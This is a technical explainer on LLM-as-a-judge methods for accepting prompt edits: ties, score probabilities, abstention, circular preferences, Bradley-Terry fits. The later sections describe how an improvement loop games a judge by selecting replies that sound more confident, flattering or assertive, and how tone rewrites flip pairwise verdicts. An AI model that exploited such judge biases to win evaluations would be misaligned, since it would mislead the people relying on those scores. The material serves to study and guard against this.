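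They tested these instructions on 100 pairs in which both answers were correct but the plain one gave a more complete explanation. Two human annotators both preferred the plain answer in 91 pairs. When the instructions told the judge to put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the plain answer only 71.5% of the time and DeepSeek V4-Flash 79.0%, and the rest of their verdicts were ties. The annotators also called a tie in only 12% to 15% of the pairs that these judges called ties. At the strictest step, meant as a stress test, GPT-5.5 chose the better answer 2.0% of the time.

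Accuracy on pairs with one plainly wrong answer stayed at 93% or higher, so a developer who checked only such pairs would have missed the problem. Zhao, Wang and Chen largely fixed it with two calls. The first rewrites each answer as a plain record of its conclusion, reasoning and gaps, and the second compares the records. The commercial judges then chose the better answer at least 97% of the time, but the two calls cost more than five times as much as one. But the first call explicitly lists missing support, so part of the judging may happen there.

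The shop's tie rate therefore depends partly on the judge's prompt. Before using a prompt, the shop should test it on two small batches, one with pairs of replies that people consider equal and one with pairs where they see a modest difference.

### Finer scores from the judge's probabilities

A judge that writes "8" usually assigns some probability to 7 and 9 as well. Suppose its probabilities for 7, 8 and 9 are 10%, 60% and 30% for the candidate's reply, and 30%, 60% and 10% for the incumbent's. The most likely score is 8 for both, so the written scores tie, but the probability-weighted means are 8.2 for the candidate and 7.8 for the incumbent.

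Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the mean of the judge's score distribution agreed better with human preferences than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with a known better answer, using the mean raised accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. Ties account for nearly all of GPT-4o's four-point gain. Its most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and the mean picked the right answer on 72% of those, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

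Asking for a finer scale was less effective. With 99 possible scores instead of 9, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied slightly more often, on 20% of the pairs. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first also tended to hurt, because the judge then put most of the probability on one score. The mean did better without an explanation in most of the scoring tests.

The same idea applies when the verdict flips with the order. If the judge gives the candidate a 95% chance of being better when it comes first and 25% when it comes second, the two written verdicts cancel out, but the average of 60% still favors the candidate. With Llama 3.1 8B on RewardBench, combining the probabilities before choosing a winner raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1%. *TrustJudge* (2025) also adds up the probabilities from both orders, and counts the result as a tie if it falls within an adjustable tolerance.

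These accuracy figures favour breaking ties, because every pair that Wang, Zhang and Choi used to measure accuracy had a preferred answer. On such pairs, guesses that are right more than half the time score higher than ties, and there is no penalty for inventing a preference between equally good answers. The shop can avoid most of the risk of invented preferences by using the differences between the means directly in rule (c). A difference of 0.02 then adds almost nothing, while a forced choice would count it as a full win.

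When a commercial model doesn't reveal its probabilities, averaging several scores for each answer can still reduce ties. In a trial on 500 prompts with four answers each, Landesberg found that averaging five scores per answer reduced the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%. Accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so most of those ties were hard to break correctly. Rescoring only the top two answers, and only when they were close, achieved most of the gain with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20. Breaking ties by answer length made the judge's preferences agree less often with the reference.

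### Letting the judge abstain

The shop can also ignore uncertain verdicts. *SCOPE* does this while limiting the error rate among the verdicts it keeps. It treats a verdict as more uncertain the closer the judge's preference, averaged over both orders of the pair, is to one half. It sets the uncertainty cutoff using human-labeled pairs.

With an error limit of 10%, each correct verdict that the rule would keep adds 0.1 points and each wrong one subtracts 0.9. The method chooses the loosest cutoff that leaves a total of at least one point. For example, five wrong verdicts require at least 55 correct ones. If the new pairs come from the same source as the labelled ones, this keeps the expected error rate within the limit for any judge, though a weak judge abstains more often.

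On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, Llama 3.1 70B was wrong on 24.5% of pairs when it had to answer all of them. With the 10% limit, it answered 54.3% of pairs and was wrong on 9.8% of those. Qwen 2.5 7B answered only 24.6%. On RewardBench, where the better answer is often more obvious, the four judges answered between 59.4% and 98.3%.

Letting the judge abstain can make its verdicts more reliable, but it also leaves fewer of them, so the acceptance test may become stronger or weaker. With symmetric errors, the factor *s* − *f* that shrinks the candidate's true edge is 2*r* − 1 for a judge with accuracy *r*. If the judge answers a share *c* of the items, the information in the test is proportional to *c*(2*r* − 1)². Assuming that the candidate's edge is the same on skipped and answered items, abstaining on MT-Bench gives Llama 3.1 70B about 23% more information than answering every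 item with order-averaged preferences. It gives Qwen 2.5 7B about 30% less, because it removes three-quarters of the verdicts.

Limiting the error rate also doesn't balance the errors between the candidate and the incumbent. If the judge is wrong on 10% of the verdicts it keeps and every error favours the candidate, a candidate that deserves to win half of those verdicts will win 60%. The shop would still need labels to find the neutral point. *SCOPE* left out pairs that people had called ties, so its error rates don't cover replies on which the candidate and the incumbent are equal.

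If the shop lets the judge abstain, it should count abstentions the same way it counts other ties. If each one gets half credit, the win rate still describes all 200 messages. Dropping abstentions is riskier than dropping ordinary ties, because the judge may abstain mostly on long or unusual messages, and those may be the ones the new prompt handles badly.

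## Can a series of pairwise wins lead in a circle?

Rule (d) compares each candidate only with the current best prompt. After ten acceptances, the shop knows that each new prompt beat the one before it, and will probably conclude that the tenth is much better than the first. That assumes preferences are transitive, so that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. If they aren't, C can beat A, and the loop can record three improvements in a row and return to the prompt it started from.

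Pairwise wins can lead in a circle when the judge is inconsistent, preferring reply A to B, B to C and C to A for the same message. Adding up wins across messages can also create a circle, even when the judge is consistent on every message.

### A circle without a single wrong verdict

Suppose the shop has 150 messages in three equal groups, and a judge that always ranks the replies from prompts A, B and C correctly:

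| Messages | Best reply | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 about refunds | A | B | C |
| 50 about late deliveries | B | C | A |
| 50 about choosing a product | C | A | B |

A beats B on refunds and product choice, which make up 100 of the 150 messages. B beats C on the 100 messages about refunds and deliveries, and C beats A on the 100 about deliveries and product choice. The lower bound for 100 wins in 150 is 0.60, so all three results pass rule (d) easily. A loop that starts with C will accept B, then A, then C again if the proposer returns to it, and this cycle can repeat indefinitely.

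Raising the confidence level or testing more messages wouldn't prevent the circle, because the wins are not due to sampling error. At 99.9% confidence the lower bound is still 0.54, and with 1,500 messages in the same proportions the 95% bound rises to 0.65. Requiring a true win rate above two-thirds would rule out circles of three. On any one message, a consistent judge can agree with at most two of the three wins, so the three win rates add up to at most 2 and the lowest is at most two-thirds. But a circle of four can have win rates of 75%, and very few small edits win even two-thirds of their comparisons.

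*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces the problem to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections and to Condorcet, who formalised it as the voting paradox. In the shop's case, the messages correspond to the voters.

Going in circles wastes rounds, but the loop can also end with a worse prompt than it started with. Suppose D is prompt C with a clumsy closing line added. D's replies rank just below C's on every message, but they win and lose against A's and B's replies on the same messages as C's do. Starting from C, the loop accepts B, then A, then D, which beats A on 100 messages. After three clear wins, the shop is using a prompt that is worse than its original on all 150 messages.

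Comparing mean scores avoids this circle. If the judge gives the best reply a 9, the second an 8 and the worst a 7, then A, B and C all average 8. A beats B by one point on 100 messages and loses by two points on the other 50, so the mean difference is zero and rules (b) and (c) both keep the incumbent. If the shop stores each prompt's mean score on a fixed set of messages, these rules can't lead in a circle, because each accepted prompt must have a higher mean than the last. If the judge rescores the prompts every round, random variation in the scores can bring an old prompt back. The circle also returns if the shop converts the scores on each message into wins and losses.

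The fixed bar doesn't prevent circles, because all three prompts clear a bar of 7.5 and rule (a) will therefore replace any of them with any other. Equal mean scores also don't guarantee that the prompts are equally good. If a bad refund reply costs the shop more than a bad product recommendation, A is the best of the three, but an unweighted mean doesn't show it.

### How often do judges contradict themselves?

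A judge that tossed a coin for each of the three comparisons among three answers would produce a circle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns are circular. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges and found one close to that rate and the other well below it. They had each judge compare models' answers to the AlpacaEval instructions in both orders, twice per order, and averaged the preferences. For each of four sets of three models, they counted the instructions on which the preferences were intransitive.

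| Gaps between the three models | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Both large | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Large, then small | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Small, then large | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| Both small | 8.5% | 20.9% |

With GPT-3.5-Turbo, position bias affected at least one of the three comparisons on more than 96% of instructions. But GPT-4-Turbo produced some circles even where all three of its preferences stayed the same when the two responses swapped places, so position bias isn't the only cause. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased intransitivity. Allowing ties also increased intransitivity.

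Both judges date from 2023, and more recent work covers newer ones, though mostly small or mid-sized models. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 news articles. On coherence, the share of triples that formed a circle ranged from 0.8% for Llama 3.1 70B to 4.1% for Mistral Small 3.1. Gupta and Kumar stress that between a third and a half of the articles contained at least one circle, but eight summaries form 56 triples, so even a rate of 0.8%, spread evenly, would put a circle in about 36% of articles. The concentration of circles in particular articles is more worrying. On Mistral Small's worst article, its judgments formed a circle in 17 of the 56 triples, and the maximum possible with eight summaries is 20.

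A newer judge isn't always more consistent. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports circles in 4.7% of tests for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

The most recent judges are in *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026), which tested GPT-5.4 nano and mini and four small open models on 200 school texts and 200 student essays that people had already rated. No judge produced a strict circle on either set, partly because the study counts a verdict as a tie if it flips when the two texts swap places, and a tie can't be part of a strict circle. Most of the judges flipped on 16% to 27% of pairs, and Gemma 3 4B flipped on well over half.

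In most of the remaining violations, A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. This happened in 4% to 29% of triples. Brocai and Becker point out that it need not be a mistake, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. Rule (d) is safe here because it never accepts a candidate on a tie, but a rule that accepts any shorter prompt that seems no worse can let small losses add up. If each of ten shortened prompts truly wins 48% of comparisons with the one before, and the log-odds of winning add up along the chain, the last prompt wins only about 31% against the original.

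Random noise doesn't explain all of the intransitivity. Chawla and colleagues asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items in each of four tasks, from the populations of cities to the quality of jokes. Suppose a model has a single ranking and adds independent noise to each item's value. If it picks A over B with probability *p* and B over C with probability *q*, both at least one half, it should pick A over C at least as often as the larger of *p* and *q*. In nearly every case, the violations of this rule were too large for such noise to explain, and they persisted when the wording and order of the question stayed the same.

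Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model mixes several rankings, each consistent, and uses different ones on different calls. A single judge would then behave like Condorcet's electorate even on a single message. A mixture often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking. For several models, however, the fitted mixture needed only one ranking, even though the test had found violations there too. Mixing rankings therefore can't be the whole explanation.

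### From single replies to whole prompts

The shop decides by the average over 200 messages, where most of the judge's contradictions cancel out. When Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo compare every pair of their 20 models, they found no circles in the overall win rates among the 1,140 possible sets of three. A few circles appeared when they assigned the order of the replies at random instead of balancing it.

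The win rates still didn't fit a single scale perfectly. For example, GPT-4-Turbo, as a contestant, tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. On a single scale, GPT-4-Turbo would also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. Xu and colleagues ranked the models by their win rate against one baseline, and repeated this with each of the 20 models as the baseline. Only 20% of models kept the same place in every ranking, and an average of 61% kept their place between any two rankings. Sampling error probably accounts for some of this. With 805 instructions, a win rate near one half has a standard error of up to 1.8 percentage points, which is enough to swap models with similar win rates even if the judge is perfectly transitive.

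Contradictions on single messages are most common when the candidate differs little from the incumbent. But random contradictions pull the win rate toward one half, so under rule (d) they mostly cause rejections. A loop that accepts any win rate above one half is much more likely to go in a circle. If three prompts are equally good and only independent noise separates them, their three comparisons form a circle a quarter of the time. By contrast, with a 5% false acceptance rate, the probability of three lucky acceptances in a row is about 1 in 8,000.

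Systematic circularity doesn't cancel out. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, describe a way to split a set of comparisons into a part that fits a ranking and a part that runs in circles. For three versions, this is simple. Let *x*(A,B) be the log-odds that A beats B, which is ln(*W*/(1 − *W*)) for a win rate *W*. The circular part is

*c* = [*x*(A,B) + *x*(B,C) + *x*(C,A)] / 3

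If the versions fit a single scale, the three terms cancel and *c* is zero. A full circle can appear only when the absolute value of *c* is larger than both the gap in strength between the best and middle versions and the gap between the middle and worst. A circle therefore requires a large *c* when the improvements are large, but only a small one when the three prompts are nearly equal.

In the example with Claude 3 Opus, the three terms are 0, 0.75 and −0.94, so *c* is about −0.06. Three equally good prompts with that much circularity would each have a 51.6% win rate against the next. A larger test set makes this kind of circle easier to enter. With 200 messages, each prompt would pass rule (d) about 12% of the time instead of 5%, and three acceptances in a row would still be rare. With 20,000 messages, all three would almost certainly pass.

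That estimate comes from a single trio, and sampling error could account for all of it. The models in Xu and colleagues' study also came from different developers, whereas the shop compares successive edits of one prompt. Many of those edits would make replies shorter, warmer or more cautious, which helps with some messages and hurts with others. The three-group example shows the same pattern, so the shop should check the win rate for each type of message as well as the total. A candidate that wins on refunds and loses on deliveries is more likely to be part of a circle than one that improves slightly on every type.

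### When scores and comparisons disagree

A judge can also contradict itself by giving one reply the higher score and then preferring the other in a direct comparison. *TrustJudge* measured these conflicts on answers to questions from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, with scores from 1 to 5 and each pair compared in both orders. Scores and comparisons conflicted on 28% of pairs for GPT-4o, 23% for Llama 3.1 70B and 37% for Llama 3.2 3B. These figures include pairs on which one method gave a tie and the other a winner, so outright reversals are rarer.

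Coarse scores cause part of the problem. When the judge scored on a 100-point scale and the researchers took the probability-weighted mean of the possible scores, conflicts fell to 15% for Llama 3.1 70B, but only to 23% for GPT-4o.

The study also checked for intransitivity in sets of four answers, again counting contradictions that involve ties. It found at least one in 11.7% of sets for GPT-4o and 7.2% for Llama 3.1 70B, or roughly 3% and 2% of triples, since each set contains four triples. Adding up the judge's probabilities from both orders reduced the percentages of sets with a contradiction to 2.8% and 1.9%. Some of that drop is automatic, because fewer ties mean fewer contradictions involving ties. But GPT-4o also agreed more often with the human-checked reference verdicts, with agreement rising from 78.7% to 81.5%.

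Rules (c) and (d) can disagree about a candidate without the judge being at fault, because a mean reflects the size of each difference and a win rate doesn't. But a judge with one stable standard wouldn't produce reversals on single pairs of replies. If they occur, the shop would need human labels to find out which method is closer to what customers want.

### What it costs to break the circle

The simplest remedy is to keep the replies of several past incumbents and compare each candidate with those too. The candidate must beat the current incumbent under rule (d) and must not clearly lose to any earlier one, which means that the upper confidence bound on its win rate against each must be at least one half. In the three-group example, a loop that starts with C accepts B but then rejects A, which beats B but loses to C, so the loop never reaches the clumsy prompt D. B still isn't the best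 prompt, since A beats it. In a true circle, no prompt beats all the others, and the result depends on where the loop started.

In StarCraft and Dota 2, strategies can beat one another in a circle. Xu and colleagues note that developers of programs that play these games tested their programs against many different opponents.

The table shows the number of judge calls needed for 16 versions, including the candidate. The judge compares each pair on 200 messages in both orders, which takes 400 calls per pair.

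| Method | New pairs per candidate | Judge calls | Result for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent only | 1 | 400 | Goes round without end |
| Incumbent and three earlier ones | 4 | 1,600 | Stops, but where depends on the start |
| Fixed anchor | 1 | 400 | Winner depends on the anchor |
| Swiss-style matching | 4 | 1,600 | May depend on the opponents met |
| Round robin with a Bradley-Terry fit | 15 | 6,000 | Calls all three equal |

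The shop can avoid most of the extra calls by running the additional comparisons only on candidates that have already beaten the incumbent. If one in ten does, checking three earlier incumbents raises the average number of calls per candidate from 400 to 520. The extra comparisons also cause a few more wrong rejections. With three extra tests at the 5% level, a candidate that is only as good as the earlier incumbents fails at least one test up to 15% of the time, but a clearly better candidate will rarely fail.

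The loop can compare versions by their win rates against a fixed anchor, which is one version that all the others face. Each version then has a single win rate, so the ranking can't form a circle. But in the three-group example, B does best if the anchor is C, C does best if the anchor is A, and A does best if the anchor is B. The anchor therefore determines which version the shop picks, and the win rates against it don't show that the circle exists.

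The anchor's strength matters as well. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiments, the strongest model, o3, beat every other model on about 500 of 750 questions, so those questions gave no information about how the others compared. Rankings that used o3 as the anchor had a correlation of 0.82 with those from a full round robin, compared with 0.96 for the mid-level Gemma 3 27B. The researchers advise switching to a stronger anchor as the versions improve. The shop would then need to judge the incumbent again each time it changed the anchor. They also recommend comparing all pairs when there are only three systems, because this takes no more calls than using an outside anchor. A loop that checks each candidate against the incumbent and one earlier version covers all three pairs, since those two versions have already been compared.

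In a round robin, every version meets every other. Xu and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the results, which gives each version *i* a single strength θᵢ such that

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(θⱼ − θᵢ))

For their 20 models, this raised the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%, after adjusting both methods for answer length. That gain is small for the number of calls a round robin needs. Sixteen versions form 120 pairs, so a round robin from scratch would take the shop 48,000 calls.

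Swiss-style matching, named after the chess tournament format, needs fewer comparisons than a full round robin because it pairs a new version only with opponents close to its estimated strength. The program updates that estimate after each match and uses it to pick the next opponent, much like a binary search. With *M* versions, it needs about log₂ *M* comparisons, which is 4 instead of 15 when *M* is 16. Xu and colleagues found that it agreed with human rankings almost as well as the full round robin. But the search relies on the versions having an order, which they lack when their wins form a circle.

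### What a Bradley-Terry fit hides

A Bradley-Terry fit always produces a ranking or a tie, even when the data contain a circle. For A, B and C, it gives three equal strengths and predicts that each pair will split 50–50, although the judge preferred one prompt in 67% of each pair's comparisons. Each prompt is best for one type of message, so the shop could do better than with any single prompt by using A for refunds, B for deliveries and C for product questions. Anyone who reads only the fitted strengths would miss this and conclude that the prompts are interchangeable.

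The fit also depends on which other versions are in the pool. Suppose the shop has saved two near-copies of C, and the three copies split their comparisons evenly. B now beats three opponents, and its average win rate rises to 58%, compared with 50% for each copy of C and 42% for A. The Bradley-Terry model ranks B first, although A beats B on 100 of 150 messages. An improvement loop is very likely to produce such near-copies, because each new prompt is an edit of an earlier one.

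When every version is compared with every other the same number of times, the Bradley-Terry order is the order of total wins. This explains why the two methods had the same correlation with human rankings for all four judges in Gupta and Kumar's study. The model is more useful when versions have been compared with different opponents, because it adjusts for the opponents' strength.

Before relying on a fit, the shop can count the circles in comparisons it already has. With *n* versions, and *s*ᵢ for the number of others that version *i* beats, Pokharel and colleagues use the formula

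number of circles = *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 − Σ *s*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ − 1)/2

Suppose six prompts have beaten 5, 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1 of the others. Of the 20 possible sets of three, 10 + 6 + 3 = 19 contain no circle, so there is one circle, among the three weakest prompts. It would not affect which prompt the shop keeps, though a circle among the top three would.

Pokharel and colleagues applied this check to three small language models that ranked homeless households and emergency patients by urgency. The share of circular triples stayed about the same as the researchers included more people, whereas their Bradley-Terry model predicts it would shrink. This is weak evidence against Bradley-Terry models in general, because theirs assumes that people are evenly spaced in urgency. Each additional person therefore widens the range of urgency and makes the average pair easier to compare. The share would stay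 constant in random samples from one population even if a Bradley-Terry model were exactly right.

They also found that the model with the fewest circles didn't give the most stable rankings. Llama had the fewest circles on all four datasets, but Qwen's rankings were the most similar on all four when they repeated the procedure, even though Qwen had the most circles on three of them.

With several judges, the fit can give more weight to those that contradict themselves less. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides the gap in strength by a separate number for each judge, which the model estimates from the comparisons alone. A judge whose preferences don't fit any ranking gets a large number and has less influence. On SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings, this raised the average rank correlation with those ratings from 49.4% to 50.5% across eight small judges.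 But the preferences of a judge that always picks the longer reply never form a circle, so this method would treat that judge as highly reliable.

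## Which rule is easier to exploit?

A loop can exploit its judge without anyone intending it to. Suppose the judge is biased toward a confident tone. Some rewrites of the shop's prompt will happen to make the replies sound more confident, and the loop will keep those rewrites because they win more often. After enough rounds, the replies may sound very confident but be less helpful than at the start. How far this goes depends on the acceptance rule, and on whether tone sways a judge more when it compares two replies than when it scores one.

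### A judge that rewards style

Let *q* be the quality of a version's replies and *x* the amount of some irrelevant feature in them, such as length or confidence. The judge responds to both:

perceived quality = *q* + *kx*

Here *k* is the weight the judge gives to the feature, and *kx* is the perceived style. Under rules (b), (c) and (d), the decision depends on the difference between the candidate and the incumbent:

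perceived gain = Δ*q* + *k*Δ*x*

In a pairwise comparison, a judge's bias cancels out if it affects both versions equally. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, similarly notes that a judge that adds a constant to every score gets the scores wrong but still ranks the outputs correctly. Language is a real example of such a bias. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports that judges' scores shift considerably with the language of an answer, yet the better of two answers in the same language came out ahead about as often in every language. The bias no longer cancels when the two answers are in different languages. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, found that most of the judges they tested favoured an English answer over one in another language, whether or not it was correct.

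This cancelling limits how much a fixed trick can gain. Suppose a rewrite makes every reply open with "Great question!" and this raises the judge's score by 0.2 points. The first candidate to do it gains 0.2 over the incumbent. Once the loop accepts that candidate, the incumbent has the phrase too, so later candidates gain nothing by using it. But a later candidate that improves the replies by 0.1 and drops the phrase now looks 0.1 worse than the incumbent, so the loop will probably reject it.

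Confidence and length come in degrees, so a candidate can be slightly more confident than an already confident incumbent, and the same trick works in every round. Suppose each step lowers quality by 0.05 but raises perceived style by 0.2, so the candidate appears 0.15 better to the judge. The shop starts with a prompt that scores 7.1.

| Accepted steps | True quality | Perceived style | Judge's score |
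|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.10 | 0 | 7.10 |
| 3 | 6.95 | 0.6 | 7.55 |
| 10 | 6.60 | 2.0 | 8.60 |
| 20 | 6.10 | 4.0 | 10.10 (above the top of the scale) |

With each accepted step, the shop loses 0.05 points of quality on a ten-point scale. Few people would notice one such loss, but twenty add up to a full point.

A confidence bound doesn't protect against this or any other systematic judge error, and testing more messages makes a harmful step more likely to pass. The next table shows how often one of these harmful steps passes, using the judge noise from the earlier example, where a single paired score difference had a standard deviation of 0.71.

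| Items | Rule (c) | Rule (d) | Rule (d), if the judge ignored style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44% | 32% | 2% |
| 200 | 91% | 77% | 0.7% |
| 500 | over 99% | 98% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | over 99% | under 0.1% |

Rule (d) accepts fewer of these steps only because it is the less powerful test, and it accepts fewer good candidates too. If the proposer offers real improvements of 0.05 as often as harmful steps, a test on 200 messages will accept 20% of the improvements and 77% of the harmful steps, so about four in five accepted candidates will make the replies worse. With human labels, the shop could learn that the neutral win rate for such a step is about 61%, not 50%, and reject a candidate that wins 58% of its comparisons.

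### When the pressure stops

With a fixed bar, by contrast, a candidate gains nothing by exceeding it. Suppose the shop lets the proposer revise one draft until it scores 7.5 and then stops. The draft needs only three stylistic steps, which lower its quality by 0.15 instead of 1.0. A higher bar gives less protection. At 9.5, the same draft would need sixteen steps, which would lower its quality by 0.8.

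The answer also depends on when the loop stops. If the shop keeps running it after a version has passed, the style the prompt has already picked up keeps raising its score. If style adds 0.6 points, a prompt whose true quality is 6.9 still meets a bar of 7.5.

When the loop keeps whichever version scores highest, under rule (b) or (c), the pressure lasts until the mean score reaches the maximum of 10, which happens by the twentieth step at the latest in the example. In practice, the mean would start rising more slowly before then, because replies that already score 10 can't gain any more, and the number of such replies grows. Real improvements to those replies also can't raise their scores.

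Direct comparison has no maximum score, so the judge can still prefer a more confident reply however confident the current best's replies already are. The only limit is that the judge may start to reject replies that are far too long or too emphatic.

The win rate is harder to exploit than the mean when the exploit has a large effect on only a few messages. Suppose a candidate contains a phrase that makes the judge give a 10 instead of a 7 on 20 of the 200 messages, and the two versions are otherwise equal. With the same judge noise as before, the mean difference is 0.3, well above the margin of about 0.13 under rule (c). Under rule (d), the candidate wins all 20 of those messages instead of the expected 10, which brings its total to about 110, just short of the required 112. A small effect on every message passes under both rules.

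So far we have used the same *k* whether the judge scores or compares. If comparing raises the weight on style relative to quality, rule (d) is easier to exploit than rule (c). Whether comparing has this effect has to be measured.

### The flip experiment

Tripathi and colleagues, whose matched replies showed how rarely pairwise judges call a tie, measured it with answers to questions from MT-Bench. The experiment had three steps:

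1. Each judge stated which of two answers it preferred, once by comparing them and once by scoring each from 1 to 7.
2. OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote the answer that the judge had liked less, making it more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering. Its instructions were to change only the tone and to leave facts, figures and even errors as they were.
3. The judge evaluated the pair again. If it now preferred the rewritten answer, that counted as a flip.

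| Judge | Flips, absolute scores | Flips, pairwise verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% |

On average, about 35% of pairwise preferences flipped, compared with about 9% of score-based preferences. The three styles worked about equally well, and large judges were no more resistant than small ones. The pairwise figures combine both orders of presenting the answers, so position bias doesn't explain them.

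A flip isn't always a mistake, since a clearer or more courteous answer may deserve to win. The experiment compared the judges' verdicts with their own earlier ones, not with the truth. It also had no neutral rewrite as a control, so some of the 35% may come from rewording alone. Neither problem explains the difference between the two methods, since both were tested on the same rewrites. The limited range of judges is a bigger problem. Tripathi and colleagues left out OpenAI's models, partly because they had used such models to write and alter the answers, and the four judges they used are now old.

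Another experiment tested whether more assertive answers could move a model up a leaderboard. It altered the answers of the three lowest-ranked of six models under each method, then recomputed the rankings. Under pairwise judging by Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B rose considerably. The shifts were smaller under absolute scoring, but its three lowest-ranked models included GPT-4, which was almost certainly the strongest of the six. Absolute scoring's resistance to changes in style is of little use if its rankings don't reflect quality.

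### Do scores resist style, or respond to little at all?

Scores may have a low flip rate because the judge gives nearly everything a 6 or a 7, so neither a change of tone nor a real improvement will often reverse the order of two answers. This wouldn't help the shop. A score that underreacts to style and quality in the same proportion still favours the same wrong candidates, and averaging over enough messages will still detect the difference.

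In two studies, pairwise comparison detected differences that absolute scores largely missed. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) tested judges of recorded speech. One judge gave 84–86% of the recordings the same whole-number score with or without added silence. When it compared the two versions directly, it strongly preferred the one without added silence, and the other won only about 7% of the time. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) adjusted a model to put more emphasis on particular values. Direct comparison detected the change, with win rates of 55–65%, but the strength of the adjustment explained less than 3% of the variation in scores on a 0–10 scale.

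Other results don't fit this explanation. In Tripathi and colleagues' test with answers that broke one, two or all three formatting instructions, the two larger judges usually identified the better answer by either method. When the worse answer was rewritten to sound more assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply if that answer broke one or two instructions, while the accuracy of the scores stayed about the same. The scores therefore reflected a real defect, and the tone had little effect on them. But a broken formatting rule is an unusually clear defect, and the helpfulness of a reply to an annoyed customer is harder to check.

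*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) has the best test of the two explanations. It uses 319 misleading pairs, in which the worse answer looks better but doesn't follow the instruction, and 1,131 human verdicts on ordinary pairs from MT-Bench. The table shows how often each method agreed with people.

| Judge | Misleading pairs, scores | Misleading pairs, comparison | Ordinary pairs, scores | Ordinary pairs, comparison |
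|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 68% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 55% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 52% | 69% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores beat its comparisons on the misleading pairs only because they were close to random. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the scores were right on 52% of these pairs, while the comparisons favored the wrong answer and were right on only 36%. This explanation doesn't hold for GPT-4o mini, whose scores were right on 78% of the misleading pairs. Those scores clearly respond to quality, and they still beat its comparisons by ten points. They were also fine-grained, because Jeong and colleagues used probability-weighted means.

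The advantage shrinks as the judge improves, and for GPT-4o it is only six pairs out of 319. On ordinary pairs, comparison was better with every judge. Part of that lead comes from tied scores, since the scores there were whole numbers. On another set of ordinary pairs, with fine-grained scores and no ties, comparison still led by 4 to 12 points.

Jeong and colleagues also read 100 explanations that a judge wrote before choosing the wrong answer. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described the flaw in the answer it then picked. So the judge often identified the flaw but gave it too little weight when the flawed answer was the more attractive of the two. Having the judge analyse each answer in a separate call before comparing them raised accuracy on the misleading pairs from 36% to 54% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 68% to 78% for GPT-4o mini. Asking for both analyses in a single call had almost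 no effect on either judge's accuracy.

The better rule for the shop depends on which of these two kinds of pair its loop produces. At first most candidates are ordinary rewrites, and comparison should do better. But every round selects for whatever the judge rates highly, so over time more of the surviving candidates will look better than they are, and comparison does worse on pairs of that kind.

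### What sways current judges

No one appears to have repeated the comparison between scores and pairwise verdicts with current judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) is the closest study, but it covers only pairwise verdicts. It tested five judges from 2026 on pairs of answers in which one answer, or the instruction, carried an irrelevant cue. The study measured how often the cue changed the verdict, then subtracted how often the verdict changed when the judge saw the same prompt again. Averaged over twelve tests, the difference ranged across the five judges from 8.6 to 11.3 verdicts in 100, with a median of 9.7. For GPT-4o, from 2024, it was 8.7.

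The total has hardly changed, but the cues that sway the judges have. The order of the answers has almost no effect on the newer judges, and they mark down padding, which GPT-3.5 Turbo favored. All five often switched away from the better answer when it was padded. Emotional tone and citations still sway them at least as much as the older judges. When the better answer included an invented citation, the newer judges tended to switch away from it.

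Some of this may be sound judgement. Padding does make an answer worse, an invented source is a reason for distrust, and GPT-4 Turbo's rewrites for tone may also have made the answers less clear. Lukassen and colleagues say that only human verdicts on the same pairs could settle this. They also found that the choice of rewrite accounted for 90% of the variation in whether a tone rewrite changed a verdict. Some rewrites swayed almost every judge and others almost none, so a rewrite that sways one judge may also sway a second.

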